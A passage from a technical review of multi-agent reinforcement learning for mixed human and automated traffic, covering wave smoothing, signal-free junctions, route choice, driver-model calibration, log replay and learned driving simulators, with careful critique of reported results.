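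This condition limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two cars should take different streets, but it does not matter which car takes which. The best street for each car then depends on the other's choice, and QMIX cannot represent this dependence unless one car can observe the other's choice.

### Flow's larger cases

Wu and colleagues used a central controller for their experiments with several learned cars. It received the position and speed of every vehicle, whereas the single car on the ring received only three measurements.

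| Road | Cars | Learned cars | Gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane ring, 230 m | 22 | 3 | 4% |
| One-lane ring, 230 m | 22 | 11 | 27% |
| Two-lane ring, 230 m | 44 | 6 | 6% |
| Figure-eight, 402 m | 14 | 1 | 57% |
| Figure-eight, 402 m | 14 | 14 | 150% |

The paper describes these as gains over traffic without automated cars. On the two-lane ring, however, the 6% gain is an increase to 3.66 m/s from 3.45 m/s, the speed of steady traffic without waves. The gains on the one-lane ring also imply a baseline of about 3.5 m/s. Human traffic with stop-and-go waves would be slower, so the gains over such traffic are probably larger than those in the table.

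On the one-lane ring with 11 learned cars, 120 m of road is empty. At the final speed of 4.44 m/s, the 11 human drivers need about 6.4 m each, which leaves about 4.5 m for each learned car. If the learned cars had to keep the same distance as the human drivers, most of the 27% gain would disappear.

On the two-lane ring, the six learned cars started together in the outer lane. They spread out until there were three in each lane, and prevented waves in both.

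#### Why one car in 14 makes such a difference

The figure-eight has two loops that cross at a junction without traffic lights. Human drivers arrive from both directions and take turns crossing, so they average only about 5 m/s. According to *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, which repeats the experiment, the learned car slows down until the others have lined up behind it. It then speeds up and leads them around the track in one line, so they no longer have to take turns.

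The length of the track roughly explains the size of the gain. The line of cars has to fit within one loop, which is 201 m long, to avoid meeting itself at the crossing. Fourteen cars occupy 70 m, leaving 131 m for the 13 gaps between them, or 10.1 m each. IDM drivers usually keep gaps of that length at about 8.1 m/s, which is close to the 7.9 m/s that a 57% gain over 5 m/s gives.

When all 14 cars are learned, they can also follow more closely. The 150% gain in the table corresponds to 12.5 m/s, but the paper's text gives about 14 m/s.

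The gain is so large because human traffic is very slow in this layout and the same 14 cars keep circulating. At an ordinary junction, new cars keep arriving from both roads, so a single car cannot gather all the traffic behind it.

### Merging traffic

*Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* applies one method to six road layouts: the one-lane and two-lane rings, the figure-eight, a junction, a motorway bottleneck and an on-ramp. For each layout, the researchers trained a single policy on several traffic densities at once, and when there were several learned cars, each used a copy of that policy. They tuned only one training setting, the discount factor. Average speed or throughput improved over simulated human driving in every layout, typically by 15 to 60%.

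At the bottleneck, four lanes narrow to two and then to one, and a fifth of the cars are learned. Below about 2,200 vehicles an hour, cars from neighbouring lanes merge without slowing down. Above this level, human drivers brake almost to a stop and take turns, so fewer cars get through. The learned cars make the lanes alternate less often by letting a group from one lane pass before the other lane moves.

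The researchers turned this behaviour into a simple rule. A learned car stops near the merge if the next car in the other lane is close and has a human driver, and moves on if that car is also learned. The rule performed about as well as the policy at most traffic levels, but worse around 2,200 vehicles an hour, where congestion begins.

At the on-ramp, a tenth of the motorway cars are learned vehicles. They slow traffic well before the ramp, so that cars can merge at a higher speed and no wave forms at the merge.

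Nobody can change lanes in either layout, so human drivers cannot overtake a learned car that holds them back. Cars that cannot enter a full road drop out of the simulation, and throughput does not include their delay. On the two-lane ring, the single learned car smoothed traffic in the neighbouring lane by flickering its turn signal, which exploits a flaw in SUMO. The researchers note that real drivers may also slow down for a car that signals.

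### SMARTS's driving tests

Zhou and colleagues tested whether several learned cars could complete their own trips without crashing. In the two-way test, cars drive in opposite directions along one road. In the double merge, they cross one another's paths before the road splits. At the unprotected intersection, they arrive from four roads and cross without traffic lights.

All seven algorithms used the same observations, actions and reward. Each car received its own position and speed, information on up to eight neighbours, and an overhead image. It could keep its lane, slow down, or turn left or right. The table compares PPO, run with separate learners, against MADDPG. Each cell gives the collision rate, followed by the share of trips completed.

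| Test | PPO, no background cars | MADDPG, no background cars | PPO, with background cars | MADDPG, with background cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way traffic | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.87 |
| Double merge | 0 / 1 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.17 / 0.80 |
| Unprotected intersection | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.70 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute MADDPG's better result at the intersection to the extra information it has about other cars during training. This does not explain why PPO did better at the double merge, which also requires close interaction. MF-AC, which also uses centralised training, had a collision rate of 0.62 at the intersection with background cars, higher than PPO's.

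Each result averages only ten episodes. PPO and MADDPG differ by 0.20 at the busy intersection, with a standard error of about 0.21 if each episode is treated as an independent trial. That difference could be due to chance, as could the one in the double merge. Larger differences are more reliable. For example, DQN trained separately for each car had a collision rate of 0.92 at the busy intersection.

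PPO's cars completed 45% of their trips with background cars, but only 7% without them. In the run without background cars they rarely crashed, so most of them ran out of time. Extra traffic should not make the intersection easier, so the two training runs probably produced quite different policies, or the table contains an error.

### Junctions without signals

Yan and Wu asked whether learned cars could replace the traffic signals at a junction. Their roads had one lane in each direction and no turning traffic. They trained policies on two neighbouring junctions of one-way roads and on a single junction with traffic from four directions. Between 400 and 1,000 cars an hour entered each lane.

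A learned car observes the speed and position of a few vehicles near the junction. These include the last car in its own group, meaning itself and the human drivers directly behind it, and the ends of the nearest groups on the other roads. The reward at each step is

(cars leaving the network) − 5 × (collisions)

The learned cars came to act much like traffic lights, although the reward includes nothing about taking turns. One car stops and holds back the drivers behind it while a group crosses on the other road, and then the two roads switch. The groups are larger on busier roads.

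Yan and Wu compared the throughput of their policies with that of several kinds of traffic signals, including some whose timing they had optimised separately for each traffic level. The signals had no yellow phase, which made them more efficient than real ones. At the pair of junctions, the policy with 33% learned cars came close to the best signals. The single junction with traffic from four directions needed more learned cars, and 50% did clearly better than 33%.

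At the pair of junctions, throughput was lower with 10% or 15% learned cars, probably because often no learned car was in a position to stop the traffic. It was also lower with 50% and 100%. A fully learned fleet could do everything that a fleet with a third of its cars learned can do, so this decline must come from the difficulty of training more cars together. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* later used TRPO at the four-direction junction, with a third of the cars learned, and achieved higher throughput than Yan and Wu's algorithm at every traffic level.

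The policies also worked on a three-by-three grid of junctions without further training. Throughput relative to the best signals fell somewhat, especially in heavy traffic, but the policies still outperformed the other methods.

The learned cars were evenly spaced, so at a 33% share there were never more than two human drivers between them. If each car instead had a one-third chance of being learned, about 13% of the gaps between learned cars would contain five or more human drivers. Control would then be less regular, and good results might require a higher share of learned cars.

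### Networks of junctions

In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) simulated 14 junctions in Colorado Springs. They switched off the signals at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them and let learned cars control those junctions.

Every learned car uses the same policy, which takes over within 30 m of a junction without signals and chooses only between stop and go. Elsewhere the car follows the IDM. The policy receives the queue length and average waiting time for each direction, and whether cars from that direction are inside the junction. Going adds the average waiting time in the car's own direction to its reward, and stopping subtracts the same amount. A conflict subtracts another point. Distant traffic does not affect the reward.

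With signals everywhere, the average waiting time was 6.17 s and 454 cars completed their trips in 500 s. The table gives waiting times with learned cars.

| Junctions controlled by learned cars | 40% learned | 50% learned | 80% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.89 s | 5.86 s | 5.76 s |
| 4 | 6.90 s | 6.63 s | 5.91 s |
| 6 | 6.43 s | 7.92 s | 6.31 s |
| 8 | 5.74 s | 6.11 s | 5.09 s |
| 10 | 5.94 s | 7.02 s | 5.95 s |

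In the best of the 25 combinations, waiting fell to 5.09 s and completed trips rose to 493. The paper calls this a 20% reduction in waiting, but the figures work out to 17.5%. Results for the other combinations vary widely. At a share of 50%, three of the five arrangements had longer waits than signals alone. Learned control of six junctions was worse than learned control of eight at every share in the table, so the choice of junctions seems to matter as much as their number.

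Waiting also increased at some junctions, which the average does not show. In the best arrangement, waiting fell from 5.27 to 0.75 s at junction 1 but rose from 12.89 to 15.76 s at junction 7. Fewer cars passed through each junction than with signals.

Waiting time includes only the time a car is stopped within 30 m of a junction. About four queued cars fit in that distance in each lane, so the figures leave out much of the delay in long queues. The number of completed trips is therefore a more reliable measure of improvement.

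Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, extended this approach to 18 junctions in the same city. They were concerned that a policy could reduce average waiting by stranding cars on a quiet side road, so their reward penalizes unequal queues. It also penalizes entering a junction when cars on conflicting paths are close.

With 90% learned cars, the average wait fell from 7.09 s with signals to 3.71 s. With an earlier learned method, the average wait was about 5.5 s. Islam and Li also measured the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any approach stayed above 60 s. With 90% learned cars, this was 140 s for their method and 375 s for the earlier one.

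With signals, it lasted the full 500 s of measurement, so at least one approach was badly congested throughout. The fixed signals were evidently a poor match for the traffic, and better timing might have closed part of the gap. The comparison with the earlier learned method is a better test of the new reward.

A built-in safety mechanism also overrides a learned car that tries to enter at a dangerous moment. With 90% learned cars, it overrode 2.85% of attempts under the new policy and 20.58% under the earlier one. With 40% learned cars, the difference was small (15.69% against 16.52%).

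Islam and Li then sent some learned cars on detours of up to 20% to junctions that had too few of them. When learned cars made up 90% of traffic, this reduced the average wait further, to 3.34 s. At 40%, it increased the wait slightly, because moving the few learned cars to one junction left others without enough.

### Choosing routes day by day

In studies of route choice, each car makes one decision per trip, and one training episode represents a day. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for such experiments. Simulated people first learn their routes over many days. Some of their cars then become automated and start learning, while SUMO calculates everyone's travel times. The automated cars accelerate, brake and keep gaps exactly as human drivers do, so differences in travel time come only from the routes.

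The simulated people in the related URB benchmark, by Akman and colleagues, always take the route with the lowest estimated travel time. The estimates start at the times on empty roads, and each trip updates the one for the route just used:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × today's travel time

Suppose route A takes 10 minutes on empty roads and route B takes 12, but traffic makes A take 14 minutes every day. The driver's estimate for A rises to 10.8, 11.4, 12.0 and then 12.4 minutes, so on the fifth day the driver switches to B. The estimate for A then stays at 12.4 minutes even if A clears, and the driver returns to A only if the estimate for B rises above that.

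The full model allows for random choices and for drivers who ignore small differences in time. Akman and colleagues turned these features off because many settings produced unstable results. Their simulated drivers are therefore more predictable than real ones.

#### Learning algorithms against simple rules

URB's main test uses three of its 29 road networks, with 222 to 1,035 drivers who each choose among four routes. Simulated human drivers learn for 200 days, then 40% of the cars become automated and train for 6,000 days while the remaining human drivers keep their routes. Before choosing a route, an automated car receives information about the routes taken by cars that left earlier that day.

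IQL and IPPO use separate learners, each rewarded based on its own travel time. MAPPO and QMIX use centralised training and reward the automated cars based on their travel times as a group. The simplest baseline is to always take the route that would be quickest on empty roads. The table gives the automated cars' average travel times in minutes, from the best of three runs.

| Method | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
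|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers before automation | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Quickest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| Random choice | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

The empty-road rule beat every learning algorithm in all three towns. QMIX was the only one of them to improve on human drivers, and only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs. Its best run saved about two seconds per trip. Training QMIX for 20,000 days did not produce better routes, and in Provins it did worse than random choice. The 6,000-day run in Ingolstadt took more than six days of computing.

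No algorithm beat the empty-road rule in St. Arnoult even when learned cars replaced all the human drivers, so the difficulty does not come only from sharing the road with people. With hundreds of cars learning at once, each has to judge four routes whose travel times keep changing with the others' choices.

The human model may also make the simple rule look better than it is. A simulated driver can abandon the quickest route after a few slow days and never discover that it has improved. In the main test, the simulated human drivers do not respond when automated cars crowd onto a route. Real drivers might move away from it or try a route that has become quieter.

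#### Who gains and who loses

Akman and colleagues report that human drivers' travel times increased in every case after automated cars were introduced. In St. Arnoult, the empty-road rule reduced the automated cars' average travel time from 3.15 to 3.01 minutes, while the human average rose to about 3.25. The average across all cars stayed at 3.15 minutes because the human drivers' delays offset the time the automated cars saved.

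*RouteRL* lets researchers choose whose delays count in the reward. A selfish car minimises its own travel time, a social car also considers everyone else's, and a malicious car is rewarded for delaying the other group. In an example based on part of Cologne, 40 of 100 cars became malicious. Human drivers arrived later and the automated cars arrived sooner, although the reward counted only the human drivers' delay.

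In a larger example in Manhattan, automated cars arrived sooner than human drivers under every reward tested. Their advantage was smaller when they made up 20% of traffic than when they made up 12.5%. This comparison is only between the two groups, so the faster group could still be slower than it was before automation.

Human drivers who keep adapting can make the result less stable. In Psarou and colleagues' two-route network, traffic can shift from the faster pattern to the slower one when human drivers have a 10% chance of switching routes. Centralised training helped some algorithms find the faster pattern sooner, but it requires travellers to share their destinations.

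## Basing the simulated drivers on recorded traffic

In most experiments so far, researchers took the simulated drivers' parameters from earlier papers or kept SUMO's defaults. Recordings of real traffic give the simulated drivers a firmer basis. A researcher can fit a driver formula to a recording, make vehicles repeat their recorded movements, or train a neural network to drive like the recorded drivers.

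### Calibration

Calibration means choosing a driver model's parameters so that its output matches measured traffic. Given a recording of one car following another, the researcher puts a simulated driver behind the recorded leader, starts it at the real follower's position and speed, and compares the two followers over time. A common error measure is the root mean square error of the gap:

E = √[ (1/N) × Σ (s_sim − s_rec)² ]

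Here s_sim and s_rec are the simulated and recorded gaps at each of N moments. A search program tries different parameter values and keeps those with the smallest E.

Fitting a driver model to recorded gaps penalises small, lasting errors that fitting to speeds would tolerate. If a simulated follower drives 0.1 m/s too fast, its speed error is negligible, but after a minute its gap is wrong by 6 m. Researchers who have only road detectors can fit traffic counts and average speeds, which contain less information about individual drivers. A model fitted to individual vehicles can also be checked against aggregate traffic data, or the reverse. *Improving the Intelligent Driver Model by Incorporating Vehicle Dynamics* (2024), for example, calibrates the IDM on individual vehicles and validates it on traffic as a whole.

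Several sets of parameters often fit a recording equally well. The desired gap of an IDM driver behind a leader at the same speed is s₀ + vT, the standing gap plus the distance covered in the time gap. At 10 m/s, this is 12 m for a driver with a standing gap of 2 m and a time gap of 1 s, and also for a driver with 5 m and 0.7 s. Both drivers therefore fit a recording in which traffic stays near 10 m/s. Their desired gaps differ at 25 m/s, where the first driver's is 27 m and the second's is 22.5 m.

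The IDM's maximum acceleration a is harder to find from such data, because it has no effect on steady traffic. On the 260 m ring, doubling Wu and colleagues' value of 1 m/s² leaves the steady speed and gap exactly the same. The stability condition from the earlier calculation, however, gives opposite answers:

| Maximum acceleration | k₂² − k₃² | 2k₁ | Small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.43 | 0.59 | Grows into a wave |
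| 2 m/s² | 1.30 | 1.17 | Dies out |

Calibrating the simulated drivers to match the steady speed, gap and flow, even perfectly, does not determine whether jams will form. A study of wave smoothing therefore needs recordings that include drivers speeding up and slowing down, and the researcher should check that disturbances grow along the simulated line of cars about as fast as along the real one.

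An average error also gives little weight to rare emergency stops. Ten minutes of recording at ten measurements a second gives 6,000 values for the gap, and a three-second emergency stop accounts for 30 of them. If the model is usually wrong by 1 m but wrong by 5 m during the stop, the root mean square error rises only from 1 m to 1.06 m. The search may well select parameters that reduce the ordinary error slightly but simulate the emergency stop badly.

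Fitting one set of parameters to everybody produces an average driver. Fang and colleagues point out that some people yield and others cut in when they face the same gap. Fitting each driver separately would help, but Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues note in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) that researchers rarely have the data. Even after calibration, the IDM and the Krauss model respond only to the car ahead, and *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (2025) links this kind of simplification to inaccurate predictions of traffic flow.

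#### Adding rare events at a set rate

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) handles dangerous behaviour separately from ordinary driving. This platform for testing automated cars uses SUMO for the roads, signals and traffic flow, and calibrates everyday behaviour on large recordings of real driving. It then adds hazards, each with a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a rear-end crash becomes possible when a driver is within 20 m of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower. The platform sets the probabilities from crash statistics so that simulated accidents are about as frequent as real ones.

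If hazards occurred at realistic rates, a test would run for a very long time between crashes. TeraSim therefore makes hazards more likely around the car under test, using a method designed to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. Sun and colleagues tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours. They estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

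In one demonstration, a driver cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a stop, then pulled away so slowly that the next car ran into it. A test with one hazard at a time would have missed this crash. The overall crash rate is less certain, because it depends on how well the probabilities of many hazards match those on real roads.

### Log replay

In log replay, a vehicle repeats its recorded trajectory whatever happens around it. Its movements are realistic as long as the learned car does nothing that would have changed the driver's behaviour. On a single lane, this assumption is reasonable for the car in front of the learned car but poor for the cars behind it, because drivers respond mainly to the traffic ahead of them.

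*Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) combined replayed traffic recordings with simulated drivers in SUMO. The lead car repeated speeds recorded on German motorways, followed by a learned car and then eight simulated drivers using a modified Krauss model. The researchers used only trajectories from congested traffic, with speeds below 18 m/s and a standard deviation above 2 m/s. They joined these trajectories with accelerations of 0.2 m/s². Getting from 5 to 15 m/s at that rate takes 50 seconds, so part of the lead car's driving was artificial.

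The learned car's speed fluctuated 54% less than that of a simulated human driver in the same position. For the cars behind it, the reduction was only 8% to 28%.

#### Training on waves from Interstate 24

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement with recordings from the I-24 motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. The work was a step towards a later road test with 100 cars.

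The researchers avoided simulating the whole motorway because a large microscopic simulation takes much longer to run and needs careful tuning before its traffic resembles the real road. One of them, Vinitsky, had difficulty with this tuning when he simulated the I-210. For the I-24, the lead vehicle replayed a recorded drive that already contained real traffic waves, so the researchers didn't have to recreate them in simulation.

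During training, one learned car followed the recorded leader, and 24 IDM drivers followed the learned car. The researchers chose IDM parameters that make traffic unstable below 18 m/s, so at those speeds any disturbance the learned car passes on grows behind it. They trained on four trajectories with many speed changes, using a random 50-second piece for each episode, and tested on six other trajectories.

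The policy receives the following observations:

- its own speed, the leader's speed and the gap between them
- its own speeds over the last half second
- the smallest and largest gaps it may keep
- target speeds for its current position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead.

The target speeds come from a separate program that smooths live traffic data. The data give average speeds for road segments about half a mile long and arrive three minutes late. A wave travelling backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so it is much closer to the car than the data show. The target speeds are therefore only a rough warning, and the car has to use its own measurements to handle the wave.

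The policy chooses an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s² once a second during training. The reward at each step is

r = −0.06 × (average fuel use) − 0.02a² − 0.6 × (1 if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005 × (time gap)

Fuel use is averaged over the learned car and the 24 drivers behind it, which rewards the car for helping them save fuel. The second term discourages hard acceleration and braking. The last two terms are meant to prevent the car from saving fuel by stopping or falling far behind. The time gap counts only when the car is moving faster than 1 m/s and the gap is above 10 m.

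Two fixed rules can override the policy. If the gap exceeds 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is larger, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². A fail-safe brakes at 3 m/s² when the time to collision is six seconds or less. It calculates this time cautiously, with the learned car's speed v increased by 13% and another 1 m/s:

time to collision = gap / (1.13v + 1 − leader's speed)

If the learned car and the car ahead both drive at 30 m/s, the fail-safe brakes at gaps up to 30 m, even though the gap is not shrinking. If the learned car drives at 15 m/s and the car ahead at 10 m/s, the fail-safe brakes at gaps up to 48 m. As in Kheterpal and colleagues' experiments, the results reflect the combined effect of the policy and its safety rules.

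Training took about six hours on 90 processors. Lichtlé and colleagues then simulated 200 vehicles behind each test trajectory, with the learned cars spaced evenly among them. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all vehicles together, compared with the same traffic made up entirely of IDM drivers.

| Test trajectory | 4% learned | 4%, with lane changes | 10% learned | 10%, with lane changes |
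|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

The paper reports fuel savings of over 15% with a 4% share of learned vehicles on trajectories with many waves, but these figures are gains in distance per gallon. A 20% gain means using 16.6% less fuel for the same distance, and the 15.4% gain with lane changes means using 13.3% less. Without the target speeds, the gain on trajectory 6 fell only from 20.0% to 16.9%, so most of the benefit came from what the car could measure itself.

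#### What happens when drivers cut in

To test how drivers cutting in would affect the results, Lichtlé and colleagues fitted a lane-changing model to data from I-24. At every step, the model gives the probability that a car cuts in, based on the gap and the leader's speed, and the probability that the leader leaves the lane. The new car appears at a random point in the gap, also based on the data, but never dangerously close to the other cars.

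At a 4% share, lane changes left more of the waves in place on trajectory 6 and halved the gain on trajectory 5. They increased the gain on the first two trajectories, although the paper describes their effect as a reduction. They also improved throughput. Large gaps let fewer cars pass a given point, and drivers who cut in fill some of that space. With lane changes and a 4% share, throughput on trajectory 6 was only 5% below that of all-human traffic. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput further.

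The lane-changing model ran only during testing, so the policy couldn't learn which gaps attract other drivers. The simulation also has only one lane. A car that cuts in therefore appears in that lane without leaving a gap in another, and the simulation can't show whether the learned car disturbs traffic in neighbouring lanes.

Replay puts real recorded waves in front of the learned car, but the drivers behind it are still IDM drivers. How much fuel they save depends partly on how strongly they would have amplified the waves without the learned car. The recordings also come from a road without these controllers. If many cars used the controllers, the ones further ahead would already have weakened the waves, and the recorded leader would no longer be typical.

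#### Replaying all the traffic

Replay becomes less reliable when recorded vehicles can approach the learned car from any side. If the learned car drives more slowly than the person it replaced, the recorded car behind may hit it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts all collisions and, separately, those the learned car caused.

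Vehicles that enter the recording late can also appear on top of a learned car that has left its recorded path. During training, *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds such a vehicle only if the learned car is within 5 m of its recorded position and about 20 degrees of its recorded direction, and the added vehicle would not hit another road user.

A recorded trajectory can score much worse when the other cars stop following the recording. On one set of scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of 15-second recorded scenes, the human driver's trajectory scores 93.5 out of 100 when all the other cars also follow the recording. The same trajectory scores 80.3 when IDM drivers replace many of those cars, because the person was reacting to cars that now move differently. *DriveZero*'s learned driver scores 95.2 in the first test and 94.3 in the second. Its 14-point lead over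 the human in the second test is mostly due to replaying the human's trajectory in changed traffic, so the first test is a fairer comparison.

### Learning to drive from recordings

A network trained on recordings can respond to the learned car, which replay cannot, and its behaviour is not limited to a formula with a few parameters. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. From each recorded situation sᵢ, the network predicts what the driver did, aᵢ, and training reduces the average error:

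L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ measures the difference between its action and the driver's. If ℓ is the squared difference, the network learns the average action, which can be one that no driver took. For example, when half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle. Generative models avoid this by learning how likely different actions or paths are and sampling one.

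#### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains the network on situations that human drivers got into. In a simulation, the network's own actions produce the next situation (this is called closed loop). Suppose the network brakes slightly late and ends up 8 m behind its leader, where the recorded drivers nearly always kept 12 m. The recordings contain few examples of an 8 m gap, so the network's next action is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse still.

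If the network had a 1% chance each second of leaving familiar situations and never recovered, 92% of its drives would still be in familiar situations after 8 seconds, but only 55% would be after a minute. A test of a few seconds can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it would be in an hour-long SUMO run.

As one remedy, Ranjan and colleagues first train their network on recorded situations, then gradually replace these with situations produced by the network's own predictions. The network still learns to match the recording, but from positions slightly off the recorded path.

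#### The Waymo benchmark

The main public comparison of learned drivers is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and has to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. *ECoSim* (2026) describes nine measured features, which cover movement, interaction with others and keeping to the road. For each feature, the evaluator builds a histogram from the 32 simulations and looks up the probability of the real outcome. The score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, and collisions count more than most other features, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

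*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition added red-light violations to the score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that SMART-R1 scored 0.786 in that edition. Cars that continued at constant velocity scored 0.399, so even a very poor driver model can score well above zero. Some rows in such comparisons come from different editions. The second paper's figures for a model called VBD, including every component score, are identical to those in an earlier table for 2024.

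In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) entered SUMO in the 2024 edition. He wrote a program that converts Waymo's maps into SUMO networks, fills in missing traffic signals and adds rules for parked cars. His simulated drivers used the Krauss model. Each driver took its speed factor from its first recorded second and drew most other parameters from random distributions.

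SUMO scored 0.653, and the best learned model in Liang's comparison, SMART, scored 0.751. SMART predicts each road user's next short movement from the previous ones, somewhat as a language model predicts text. SUMO was furthest behind in speeds and accelerations. In the closest of SUMO's 32 simulations, road users were on average 5.8 m from their real positions, compared with 1.5 m for SMART. Liang had to guess the cars' routes, which probably explains part of this difference, since a car that turns soon ends up far from one that goes straight.

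He also ran three of the simulators for 60 seconds.

| Simulator | Collision rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| SMART | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.1% | 15.3% |

TrafficBots shows how badly errors can build up. SMART was much more stable and collided slightly less often than SUMO, so learned models don't always become unstable within a minute. It still made mistakes that SUMO's right-of-way rules are meant to prevent. In one scene, about 50 seconds in, cars turning left failed to yield to oncoming traffic and several collided. Both learned models date from 2024, and newer ones may stay stable for longer.

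A high score does not guarantee a good simulated driver. The official evaluation covers only selected road users, and some developers now train on the score directly. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward when refining a model by reinforcement learning. Such training can correct real faults, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about behaviour the score does not measure.

### Drivers trained against copies of themselves

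In self-play, every vehicle uses the policy being trained, so the other drivers improve along with it. Self-play needs no recorded driving, and it can train the policy among many kinds of driver, from nearly random ones early on to competent ones later. But nothing makes the policy drive like a person. If the reward is only for arriving safely, cars may learn to reverse to their destination or keep to the wrong side of the road, as long as the other cars have adapted to it.

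Cornelisse and colleagues, who include two of GPUDrive's developers, corrected this with a small amount of human driving. They worked in PufferDrive, a newer simulator that also starts from Waymo's recorded scenes. First they trained a network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of driving. Then they trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimised

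L = L_PPO + λ × D(anchor, policy)

L_PPO is the usual loss of the PPO algorithm. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the anchor's, and λ sets the weight of D. Training calculates D in situations the policy itself reaches, so the anchor still influences the policy after it has left the recorded path.

Training used 20 billion steps, the equivalent of 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then ran each policy among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes.

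| Training | Human driving used | Collisions it caused | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART, refined in closed loop | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The most realistic model by Waymo's measure was therefore not the safest. The anchor also made crashes milder. The share of crashes in which speed changed by more than 15 mph at impact fell from 23% to 2%. Without the anchor, the cars rushed because discounting favours early rewards. They finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored policy, which kept longer gaps and yielded more often.

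With the anchor, the share of cars leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. The people in these tests were also replayed from recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how real drivers would respond to the policy.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed traffic. When tested in replayed traffic, these policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than any policy in the table. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars. The policies had become good at avoiding vehicles that never react, but this skill did not fully carry over to traffic that responds to them.

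Self-play can go wrong in the opposite way. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. In the researchers' own test scenes, the cars chose the correct turning lane and crossed junctions without collisions. On other benchmarks, they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on others to cooperate. Training among copies of itself gives a car little incentive to learn to handle drivers who refuse to yield.

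#### The test can hide the difference

*DriveZero* allows a direct comparison, because its simulator can mix replayed vehicles, IDM drivers and copies of the policy in one scene. The standard version trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, using 922,703 recorded scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM drivers. In another version, the policy also drove some of the surrounding cars.

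Self-play improved the nuPlan results only slightly. Xiaomi's team attributes this to the benchmark's reactive traffic, which consists of IDM drivers, so a car gains little from knowing how to handle more natural behaviour. The team still chose the self-play version for real roads because it expected that version to prepare the car better for real drivers, though the benchmark can't confirm this. If the same formula controls the traffic in training and in the test, a better driver model may bring no visible benefit.

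### Waymo's virtual human driver

In June 2026, Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reported on ReD (Reference Driver), a model from Waymo. Both the article and Waymo's own account describe a test that compares this virtual driver with the robotaxis, although the headline could suggest a new kind of simulated traffic for training.

According to Waymo (2026), ReD models a careful, competent human driver and serves as a benchmark for avoiding collisions. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology. It uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low. The model continually updates its predictions of what others will do. As a conflict develops, it chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and it can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. An older Waymo model, NIEON, mainly predicted when an attentive person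 would begin to react.

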